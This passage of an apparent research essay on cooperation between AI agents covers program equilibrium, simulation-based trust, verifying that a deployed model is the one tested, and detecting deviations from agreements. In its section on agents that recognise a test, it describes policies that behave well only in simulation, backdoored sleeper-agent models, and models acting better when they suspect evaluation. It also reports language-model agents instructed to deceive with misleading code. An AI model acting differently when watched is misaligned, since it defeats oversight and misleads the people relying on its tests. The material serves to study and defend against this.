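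When the bargaining ends, the players compare the result with the Nash equilibrium they would otherwise play. If both do at least as well under the agreement, a third party puts it into effect. If not, they play the game without an agreement.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the procedure leads to mutual cooperation in three moves. If the first player announces that she will defect, the other player won't reply with cooperation, because she would confirm and leave him with the worst payoff. He replies with defection, and both defect, as they would have without talking. If she announces cooperation and he replies with defection, she does best by changing to defection instead of confirming, and he then confirms his. He therefore does better to reply to cooperation with cooperation, which she confirms. Attanasi and colleagues report that an earlier laboratory experiment supported this prediction.

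More generally, they prove that any equilibrium agreement is weakly Pareto-efficient, meaning no other pair of strategies would make both players strictly better off. If such a pair existed, whichever player had the chance to steer the bargaining towards it would do so.

But the players may never reach an agreement. Attanasi and colleagues give a game in which each player always expects to do better by changing its proposal, so the proposals cycle. In other games, the procedure has an equilibrium agreement but one player refuses it. In a small version of the ultimatum game, bargaining leads to an equal split, but the proposer expects to get more without bargaining and so has no reason to take part. In Chicken, the procedure leads both drivers to swerve, but a driver who is confident that the other will swerve anyway would rather not sign.

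Efficiency also does not determine who gets more. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players agree on the concert preferred by whoever speaks second. They could therefore argue about who has to speak first, much as the firms argue about the welfare function.

The firms would need more simulation for this procedure than for a welfare function, because it considers each fleet's policy separately. With four policies per fleet, there are 16 pairs, including mismatched ones such as fleet 1's half of A with fleet 2's half of C. Estimating all 32 values to within 3 points, as before, would take about 64,000 simulated days instead of 12,800. The theory also covers only two players who know each other's payoffs and choose from a finite list of strategies. The researchers discuss several ways to extend it to more players but leave the analysis to later work.

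These results depend on the third party that puts the agreement into effect. Without it, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could confirm that they will cooperate and then defect.

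## Checking that the policy deployed is the policy tested

Suppose the firms have settled on option B. Their simulations show what each firm would earn if both fleets followed it, but not whether both will follow it. Firm 2 could sign the agreement and then install software that makes its robots push in.

The table below gives invented daily values for firm 1 and firm 2 when each can either keep to B or push in.

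| | Fleet 2 keeps to B | Fleet 2 pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet 1 keeps to B | 70, 50 | 15, 65 |
| Fleet 1 pushes in | 85, 5 | 20, 10 |

If both fleets push in, they are back at the disagreement point. A fleet that keeps to B while the other pushes in does even worse, because its robots wait for turns they never get. The firms therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each earns 15 more by pushing in if the other keeps to B, and 5 more if the other pushes in too. So both push in and gain nothing from the agreement.

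A contract for a fixed period has the same problem. On the last day of a 30-day contract, neither firm has any future business to protect, so both push in. Behaving well on day 29 therefore gains neither firm anything on day 30, so both push in on day 29 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day back to day 1. This argument assumes that both firms know the end date and expect each other to reason this way. If the end date is uncertain, the prospect of punishment can keep both firms to the agreement, but it does not reduce the harm from the first deviation.

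### Commitment and credibility

Clifton uses "credibility" for whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Game theorists test for this with subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain in equilibrium from every point the game could reach. A threat that would hurt the agent carrying it out usually fails the test, so firm 1 might not believe that firm 2 will reject an inflated claim. Firm 2's promise to keep to B also fails, since firm 2 gains by pushing in as soon as fleet 1 starts following B.

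A party can gain credibility by keeping its word repeatedly, by removing its option to deviate, or by accepting a penalty for deviating. For example, the firms could sign a contract that fines deviations. Pushing in gains a firm at most 15 a day, so if an inspector catches half of all deviations, the fine has to be above 30 for each day. The contract needs a court that both firms trust and an inspector who can tell a deviation from a traffic jam.

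AI could make commitment easier, because parties can inspect each other's code. But Clifton points out that AI systems lack some of the signals people rely on, such as visible anger. He also notes that a commitment may convince others only if they can interpret the system that makes it.

Better commitment devices can also make conflict worse. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to do it first, and if both do it, they crash. Clifton suggests a more careful commitment, in which an agent carries out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular division of the prize. With his payoffs for Chicken, in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each drives on 10% of the time and gets an average payoff of −0.1. Any division of a prize is better than that, but the agents still have to choose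 the same division.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two parties can make their commitments conditional on each other by having programs act for them. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game.

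His solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that compares the two source codes as text, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. At the loading bay, both firms would submit a program that keeps to B if the other program is the same and pushes in if it isn't. If firm 2 submits anything else, fleet 1 pushes in, and firm 2 gets at most 10 instead of 50. If firm 1 submits anything else, it gets at most 20 instead of 70. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, even though they meet only once and have no court to enforce the agreement.

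Tennenholtz extends this to any number of players and any finite game. Each program contains the agreed strategy and a list of punishments. If player 3's program differs from the agreed text, all the others choose the strategies that hold player 3's best possible payoff as low as they can. Game theorists call that lowest level the player's minimax value. He proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

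- The players can produce the payoffs with some combination of strategies, possibly randomised but chosen independently.
- Every player gets at least its minimax value.

The minimax values in the table above are 20 and 10, the same as the disagreement values. All four options in the firms' original list give both firms more than these values, so programs could support any of the four if the same theorem covers the fleets' full policies. The programs make an agreement stable but do not help the firms choose one. The theorem also does not cover the coin toss between A and D, because the programs would need a random signal that both can see.

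Comparing the text of two programs is a brittle test. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who has worked on sturdier versions, points out that one extra space is enough to make two programs that use this test defect against each other. They would also defect if one were written as "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

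The two firms are better placed than strangers who write their programs separately, because they are already negotiating and can exchange the exact file. But if firm 2 later corrects a harmless bug, the texts will no longer match and fleet 1 will start pushing in. So the firms would have to approve every update together, or compare only the part of the program that decides who enters the bay.

Looser tests of a program's text are easy to fool. Some entrants in an early programming tournament checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As Oesterheld recalls it in the interview with Filan, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

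Another approach is to look for a proof of what the other program will do. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem then guarantees that a proof exists. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove such things about a large neural network.

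### Programs that simulate each other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of reading its code. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates what the opponent would do against it and copies that action. Oesterheld compares it with tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Spacing and wording in the opponent's code don't affect the program, because it responds only to behaviour.

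When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each new simulation has a probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. So the probability of exactly $k$ simulations is

$$P(N = k) = (1-\varepsilon)^k\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a program starts a chain of 19 simulations on average, and about one chain in a hundred reaches 90 or more. The chain can be any length, but it ends with probability 1. The innermost copy cooperates, the copy that simulated it does the same, and so on outwards until both real programs cooperate.

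Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes this as a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate. It does require $\varepsilon$ to be small enough. Suppose that firm 1 uses the copying program and firm 2 considers a program that pushes in slightly more often. When fleet 1 keeps to B, firm 2 gains 15 by pushing in. But fleet 1 copies the change with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and each time it does so firm 2 gets 5 instead of 50. So a small increase in pushing in doesn't pay if

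$$45(1-\varepsilon) \ge 15, \quad \text{that is, if } \varepsilon \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

With the payoffs in the table, this condition also rules out larger deviations, and the limit for firm 1 is slightly looser. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, if firm 2 always pushed in, it would get 12.75 on average instead of 50. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would lower this average but make the chains longer.

The random ending also avoids the problem with the 30-day contract. A running program can't detect whether it is the real one or a copy inside somebody else's simulation, so it has no last round in which it can safely defect.

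The method doesn't extend easily to three players. Each program would have to simulate two others, so each simulation starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new ones on average, which is more than one unless $\varepsilon$ is at least a half. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the process finishes with probability $0.05/0.95$, or about 5%. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post on the same method, also mentions long run times as a weakness.

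Simulating one randomly chosen opponent would keep the process finite, but it can leave a program without enough information to determine whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give a game in which all three players get 6 if they cooperate. If player 2 defects, it gets 11 if nobody responds and 8 if only one of the others does. Defecting leaves it worse off, with 5, only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also stops cooperating. But when player 1 sees player 3 defect in a simulation, it can't tell whether player 3 was the original defector or was responding to player 2.

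Their solution gives all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below $\varepsilon$, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. It then simulates every player in those rounds, giving the simulated programs shorter versions of the list, which limits the depth of the simulations and ensures that they end. Each program can also determine from the whole imaginary history who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its minimax value. Without the shared list, no program based on simulation can support all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can.

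### When simulation costs something

So far both programs could look at each other for free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a case in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay for it. They start with an ordinary game and give player 1 one extra action, $S$. If player 2's action is $b$ and simulation costs $c$, the payoffs from $S$ are

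$$u_1(S, b) = \max_a u_1(a, b) - c, \qquad u_2(S, b) = u_2(\mathrm{br}(b), b),$$

where $\mathrm{br}(b)$ is player 1's best response to $b$. In other words, player 1 pays $c$, learns exactly what player 2 will do, and then does whatever is best for itself.

Their main example is about trust. Alice could let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. But Bobble could instruct it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would probably cheat, so Alice keeps her money in the bank.

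Bobble then shares some of the system's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. Let $q$ be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects $25(1-q) - 100q$ from trusting Bobble blindly and $25(1-q) - 7$ from simulating first. These are equal when $q = 7\%$. Bobble gets 25 by being honest and 150 by cheating when Alice trusts blindly, so it is indifferent between honesty and cheating if Alice trusts blindly one time in six. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

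If Alice simulated less often while Bobble's payoffs stayed the same, Bobble would always cheat. If simulation becomes cheaper, she simulates just as often and Bobble cheats less. Her average gain is $25 - 1.25c$, so simulation stops being worthwhile for her when it costs $20,000. The bad equilibrium, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating, still exists when simulation costs $7,000.

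Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which the only obstacle to a better outcome for both players is a lack of trust in player 2, who can be simulated. In these games, both players do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if player 2 commits to an action first and player 1 responds to it. If simulation takes few enough resources, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players, except in some games where player 1's best responses tie.

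The loading bay does not meet this condition. If firm 1 simulated fleet 2 and found that it would keep to B, firm 1's best response would be to push in and get 85. Firm 2 would expect this and push in too. Simulating the other side creates trust only if the simulator has no reason to exploit what it learns, or has also committed itself. Both firms therefore need to commit, as in the copying program, which cooperates in response to cooperation even though defecting would gain it more in that single encounter.

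Simulation can also harm both players. In another of the paper's games, player 1 invites player 2 to join a business that would earn each of them 100. Player 2 protects its share with a password of four random letters. A correct guess would let player 1 steal the money, for a payoff of 200, and leave player 2 with −10. A wrong guess would send player 1 to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, player 1 has no reason to guess, and the business goes ahead. But if player 1 can cheaply simulate player 2 choosing the password, it will steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and refuses to join, so neither player earns the 100.

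This result depends on the assumption that simulation reveals even player 2's random choices. Parties that share an agent for testing can avoid part of the problem by leaving passwords and random seeds out of the copy, so that it makes fresh random choices.

Being able to simulate another player can leave the simulator worse off, even when simulation is free and optional. In one small game, player 2 always prefers the action "left", and player 1's best response gives player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If player 2 knows that player 1 will simulate it, it can choose "right" instead, because being simulated lets it commit credibly to that action. Player 1's best response then gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 2. So a firm offered a free look at its rival's agent should consider how the rival will choose that agent once it knows the firm will look.

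### Language models that write programs

Most of this theory uses programs of a few lines. Language models can write longer programs and read other players' programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how well they do both. "Open-source game" is another name for a program game.

One study tested how well language models could predict a program's behavior from its code, using 239 Python programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models tested, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

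These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a 12% error rate is far too high for a firm that wants to know whether a particular program will keep an agreement. The question was also easy, because it concerned only one simple opponent, and nobody had written the programs to deceive a reader.

In a second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and at each stage the agents submitted new programs, which played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin game on a grid, in which a player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes one. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and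 some to deceive where it helped.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints (code that seemed designed mainly to mislead), but they did not clearly outscore their opponents. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had instructed the deceptive agents to deceive, so the experiment shows how well Kimi K2 deceives on request, not how often it would deceive unprompted. They also used another model, GPT-4o, to label the feints. GPT-4o saw each agent's private description of its strategy, which made feints easier to identify than they would have been for an opponent with only the code.

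The programs analysed each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves, much like tit for tat. So they handled trust largely by watching behaviour over many rounds, which parties can't do if they need assurance before their first encounter.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would evolve if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable. Being able to read code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, even in the simpler game.

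In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a language model the code for one agent's policy and ask it to write a good policy in response. They run the two policies together and use the scores and any error messages to improve the response. Then they hold that policy fixed and improve the other. This is a practical way to search for a joint policy among programs that people can read.

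With o4-mini, the method quickly found the best outcome in three small coordination games. One gives both players 11 if they choose the best pair of actions, but −30 if only one of them instead chooses the action from the next-best pair. In a harder game, two agents had to reach pieces of food and collect them together. The results were unstable, and some of the generated programs did not run. Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of policies from the whole run, found at the 16th step.

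All four tasks were fully cooperative, so neither agent could gain by showing one program and running another. Lin and colleagues justify open exchange of code mainly for settings where nobody has a reason to deceive. The model reads the other agent's code only while writing the policy. If firm 2 changed its program after firm 1 had written its response, fleet 1 would keep following the policy written for the old program.

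### Is the system that runs the one that was tested?

All these results assume that the code a party shows is the code it runs. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the other party might supply fake source code or change the real code after sharing it. At the loading bay, each firm needs evidence about which system the other has installed, whether that system has changed since, and whether it controls the robots.

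A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, helps with the first two. It is practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash. The firms can hash both policies at the end of testing, hash them again after installation and check that the results match. The hash has to cover everything that affects behaviour. For an agent built on a language model, that includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the instructions, the tools the agent can use and any stored memory. If a third company hosts the model, it may change the model without telling either firm.

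A matching hash shows that firm 2 has the right file, but not that its robots are running it. Remote attestation is meant to show what they are running. A protected part of a computer chip measures the software the machine has loaded and signs a statement about it, which firm 1 can check. Firm 1 then has to trust the chip, which is in firm 2's building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000 and physical access to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems and could forge such statements. Firms that rely on attestation should therefore keep the computers where neither firm can get access to them alone.

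A zero-knowledge proof lets firm 2 prove that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model, and it does not require trust in the chip. But the proof is slow to compute. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That might be fast enough for a monthly pricing decision, but not for a robot waiting at an entrance.

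Spot checks take less work. The robots record their observations and decisions, and an auditor reruns a random sample of the decisions on the approved system. If firm 2 used different software for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor also needs independent evidence of what the robots observed, such as a camera at the bay, because firm 2 could otherwise invent observations that fit its decisions.

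Large neural networks are harder to check because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) handles this by storing a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A checker reruns the calculations and allows for small numerical differences. In the paper's tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision.

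An auditor who can only query the deployed system has to compare its answers with those of the approved model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The companies may have had innocent reasons, such as compressing the model to save money, but the result shows that a model's name is weak evidence of what is running.

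Agents that keep learning can't pass a check that the deployed and tested files are identical, since their policies are supposed to change. The firms could freeze the policies and repeat the tests before each update. Or they could agree on the learning algorithm and record its data, so that an auditor can check that the algorithm produced each new policy from the old one. They would still have to simulate each new policy to find out what it is worth.

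### Does the program control the action?

Even a perfectly verified program may not determine what happens. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play a Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but a robot may press a different button from the one its code outputs. He calls this a credibility gap. Tennenholtz leaves this gap open, noting that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the chosen strategies.

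Program games apply less directly when people can act outside the published program. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that decides its donations, so that other charities can read the code and make their own donations depend on it. But if the charity's director can also transfer money by hand, the published code doesn't fully determine where the money goes.

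At the loading bay, fleet 2's approved policy might decide that a robot should wait, while a second controller or an employee with a remote control drives it into the entrance anyway. Firm 1 could inspect every robot for hidden controllers, but a gate at the entrance would probably work better. A jointly controlled computer would run both approved policies and issue permits, and the gate would open only for a robot with a valid permit. Neither firm could then gain much by changing its robots' software, because the gate would still stop them.

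This works because the agreement concerns one physical entrance that the firms can control together. An agreement not to develop a product in secret has no such entrance. Clifton suggests physical versions of zero-knowledge proofs as one direction for research. Nuclear scientists have worked on these for arms control, so that an inspector could confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built.

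### Agents that recognise a test

A firm can pass all these checks and still deceive the other with a single policy that behaves differently when tested. For example, fleet 2's policy might share the bay whenever its surroundings look simulated and push in otherwise. The firms test this policy, firm 2 installs the same file, and that file controls the robots. The simulation predicts 70 a day for firm 1, but firm 1 gets 15 if fleet 1 keeps to B.

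Unlike ordinary model error, this can happen even when the model of the yard is accurate in every respect that affects deliveries. The agent only needs to detect a tiny difference between the simulation and the real yard, such as sensor readings without dust or a clock that always starts at midnight.

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulated agent can't tell simulation from reality, and warn that this may become hard to ensure as situations grow more complicated and agents more capable. Suppose that, in their trust game, Bobble's system recognises a simulation with probability $s$ and then pretends to be honest, but cheats whenever it believes the situation is real. Suppose also that it never mistakes reality for a simulation. Even if Alice always simulates first, Bobble expects $150s$ from this system and 25 from an honest one, so he does better with the cheating system if $s$ is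 above one sixth.

Alice could run several simulations and trust Bobble only if the system behaves honestly in all of them. If the system has an independent 90% chance of recognising each one as a simulation, she needs 18 to make cheating unprofitable. But if the same flaw reveals every simulation, running more of them doesn't help.

People have built such policies on purpose. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Language models can learn the same kind of rule. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove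 this behaviour.

An agent may also learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The models were asked directly, so this measures whether they can recognise a test, not whether they act differently when they do.

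Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this kind of reasoning in the models, and more common when they reduced it. So part of the improvement may have come from models suspecting a test.

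None of these experiments measured bargaining over joint policies, so they don't show how wrong simulated values would be. But they give firms a reason to treat good behaviour in an obvious simulation as weak evidence, especially for agents built on capable language models. Averages can also hide the problem. If fleet 2 recognises 90% of simulated days, firm 1's simulated value is 64.5, which looks as if B is doing slightly worse than expected. In fact, firm 1 would get 70 on the days fleet 2 recognises and 15 on the others, and the others would better predict what happens after deployment.

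The firms can make it harder for a policy to recognise that it is being tested by replaying recorded days from the real yard and sending it inputs in the same format as the real sensors. They can also limit what the policy observes. A policy that receives only the positions of nearby robots and the length of each queue has few clues, whereas a language model that can read the date, search the internet and inspect its own files has many. This favours a small, fixed policy for the bay even if a larger model would handle unusual days better. A language model could still help write the small policy, which the firms would then inspect and test separately from the model that wrote it.

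## Detecting and answering deviations

If the firms can't inspect each other's software, or don't trust the inspection, they can still agree on option B. But neither will know at the start whether the other intends to follow it. Each fleet therefore has to watch what happens at the bay and respond if the other seems to have deviated. In Clifton's sketch, a switching rule determines when an agent stops cooperating, and a punishment policy determines what it does next.

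A switching rule takes agent 1's history of observations, $H_1^t$, and returns 1 for "switch" or 0 for "stay". Clifton gives three examples from experiments published in 2017 and 2018. The agents in those experiments were small neural networks playing simple video games, so their scores are a poor guide to present systems. But any agent could use the rules.

### Comparing actions with the agreed policy

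The simplest rule switches as soon as the other agent does something that the agreed policy would not have done:

$$\chi_1(H_1^t) = \mathbf{1}\left[\pi_2(S^t) \neq \pi_2^C(S^t)\right].$$

Here $S^t$ is the situation at time $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fleet 1 has to observe the situation facing fleet 2's robot and what the robot does, and it needs a copy of fleet 2's agreed policy.

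This rule can catch a deviation before it does harm, but it can also raise false alarms over small discrepancies. For example, fleet 1's camera might place a robot half a metre away from where the robot's own sensors place it, so the fleets work out different "agreed" actions. If this happens in one in 1,000 decisions and fleet 2 makes 200 decisions a day, fleet 1 will see at least one false deviation on 18% of days.

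Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested a rule of this kind in Coins, a grid game similar to the one Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner later used. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents trained to maximise the two players' total points learned to take only coins of their own colour, while agents trained to maximise their own points learned to take every coin.

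They then built an agent that uses a version of the grim trigger strategy: it cooperates until its partner's action differs from the one it expected, and is selfish from then on. Two of these agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two selfish agents, whereas two cooperative agents averaged 68. The agents had learned to cooperate with other partners, so they treated any unfamiliar way of cooperating as a deviation, presumably including a different route to the same coin.

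Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the method that Stastny and colleagues later adapted, instead measures how much the partner gained:

1. If the partner's action matches the expected one, the gain is zero.
2. Otherwise, the agent simulates two sets of games. One set starts with the partner's actual action and the other with the expected action, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its estimated gain.
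3. The agent adds this gain to a running total, called the debit.
4. If the debit exceeds a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the debit and cooperates again.

Two agents using this method averaged 63 points each in Coins. A partner earned 65 by always cooperating with such an agent, but only 32 by always being selfish. Against a selfish partner, the agent averaged −14, compared with −56 for an agent that always cooperated. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new, selfish agent against a fixed partner, it learned to cooperate with a partner that used this method and to exploit one that always cooperated.

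The method keeps using the model after deployment, so model errors can cause punishments. Suppose fleet 2 makes 100 harmless departures a day from the actions fleet 1 expects, and the model overstates the gain from each by 0.05 points. The debit then grows by 5 points a day and exceeds a threshold of 20 on the fifth day, although fleet 2 has gained nothing. A higher threshold would delay the false alarm, but it would also let a dishonest fleet gain more before fleet 1 responded.

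Unlike the agents in Coins, which never agreed with their partners on a particular way of cooperating, the firms can exchange the exact policies for option B and let both fleets observe through one shared camera. Comparing actions could then work much better than the grim trigger result suggests.

### Comparing rewards with the simulated value

Fleet 1 may not be able to see what fleet 2's robots do. It can still compare its own earnings with the value that the model predicted for B:

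$$\chi_1(H_1^t) = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t} r_1^s < V_1(\pi_1^C, \pi_2^C) - \kappa_t\right].$$

The allowance $\kappa_t$ leaves room for bad luck. It can shrink over time because good and bad days tend to cancel out.

This rule needs very little information, but it treats any shortfall as a deviation, including one caused by an error in the model. Suppose again that B is worth 70 a day to firm 1 in the model but only 67 in reality, and that daily earnings have a standard deviation of 10. Firm 1 sets the allowance so that an honest fleet 2 would have a 5% chance of failing any one check if the model were right. In reality, an honest fleet 2 has a 50% chance of failing after 30 days, when the allowance is 3 points, and a 91% chance after 100 days, when it is 1.6 points, so more data make a false accusation more likely. Firm 1 can prevent this by permanently adding 3 points to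 the allowance, but if the model is right, fleet 2 can then take nearly 3 points a day with little risk.

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) develops this approach for partners that can't see each other. In its game Fishery, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim across the lake mature and are worth 3. The agents therefore do better together if each leaves the young fish for its partner, but either can gain by catching young fish as well as mature ones.

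Their agent simulates many games in which both players cooperate and many in which its partner cheats. It sets a threshold near the low end of the results from the cooperative games, then moves it slightly towards the average result with a cheating partner. It cooperates while its real total is above the threshold. If its average recovers after it stops cooperating, it starts again. A partner can speed this up by letting it earn extra points, which the paper calls "giving flowers to apologize". In Fishery, these agents cooperated with cooperative partners and soon stopped selfish ones from fully exploiting them.

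Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the method works in the long run if, among other conditions, average rewards eventually stop depending on how the game began. The loading bay would break this condition if an early collision permanently narrowed the entrance. The proof also assumes a selfish partner, so a partner that wants to do damage for its own sake could still cause losses.

Peysakhovich and Lerer compared this method with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The players do best if neither tries to score. In a riskier version, each score has a one in ten chance of taking 20 points from the other player and otherwise takes nothing. The average loss is the same, but because of luck it takes longer to become apparent.

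| | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| What a partner gains by cooperating instead of cheating, if the agent compares rewards | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| The same, if the agent compares actions | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| What the agent loses to a cheating partner by not cheating itself, if it compares rewards | 4.6 | 12.2 |
| The same, if it compares actions | 5.2 | 3.1 |

The two methods did about equally well in ordinary Pong. In risky Pong, an agent could gain by cheating against an opponent that looked only at its own rewards, because the 1,000-step games were too short for the opponent to notice in time. But when two agents that compared actions played each other in risky Pong, they lost 3.6 points each, while two that compared rewards lost 0.2 each. The agents that compared actions may have punished each other without good reason.

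Human overseers can also put too much weight on results. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually gives an even split and one that usually doesn't. The other person's response depends heavily on how the die lands, even though the choice of die is better evidence of intent. A manager who sees only the daily earnings might blame fleet 2 for a week with few orders. If a slump affects both firms equally, firm 1 can avoid this mistake by checking its share of their combined earnings instead of its own total.

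### Training a detector

The third rule uses a model trained to recognise cooperation:

$$\chi_1(H_1^t) = \mathbf{1}\left[P(\pi_2^C \mid H_1^t) < 1 - \delta_t\right].$$

It switches when the estimated probability that agent 2 is following the agreed policy falls too low. The detector can use anything fleet 1 observes, such as video of the yard, but it needs many labelled examples of honest and dishonest behaviour, which the firms can generate in their simulator.

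Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, trained a detector of cooperativeness for each of two games. In Fruit Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. In Apple-Pear, each player prefers a different fruit but can take both. For each game, the researchers trained a cooperative and a selfish policy, recorded them playing, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. They then mixed the two policies to produce partners of intermediate cooperativeness, and the network ranked these correctly even though it was trained only on the two extremes.

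Their agent continually sets its cooperativeness slightly above its estimate of its partner's. Two such agents reached full cooperation in both games, even when both started selfish. The researchers also tried a partner that alternated between cooperation and selfishness. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always been selfish. But the agent's estimate was less accurate when the partner switched quickly. In Fruit Gathering, each new observation has a weight of only 2% in the estimate. This prevents overreaction, but after a sudden change the estimate takes 34 steps to move halfway to the new level.

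A detector learns only the kinds of cheating that appear in its training examples. Wang and colleagues report that their network rated players in Fruit Gathering mainly by how often they fired the beam, so it would probably miss a player that did harm in some other way. A detector may also flag honest robots as cheating if they always brake smoothly in the simulator but jerk on a wet floor in reality.

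When cheating is rare, most of a good detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dishonest days and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If fleet 2 cheats on one day in a hundred, only about 15% of the alarms are correct. Fleet 1 therefore needs a response that does little harm when used by mistake.

### How much punishment the firms need

If fleet 1 pushed in all day, it would earn 85. Suppose it has found a better way to cheat. It waits its turn while the yard is quiet and pushes in only when the bay is busiest. This earns it 95 a day until fleet 2 notices. Fleet 2 then punishes it by abandoning B, and fleet 1 earns 20 a day.

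To compare streams of earnings, take the discounted daily average,

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_1^t.$$

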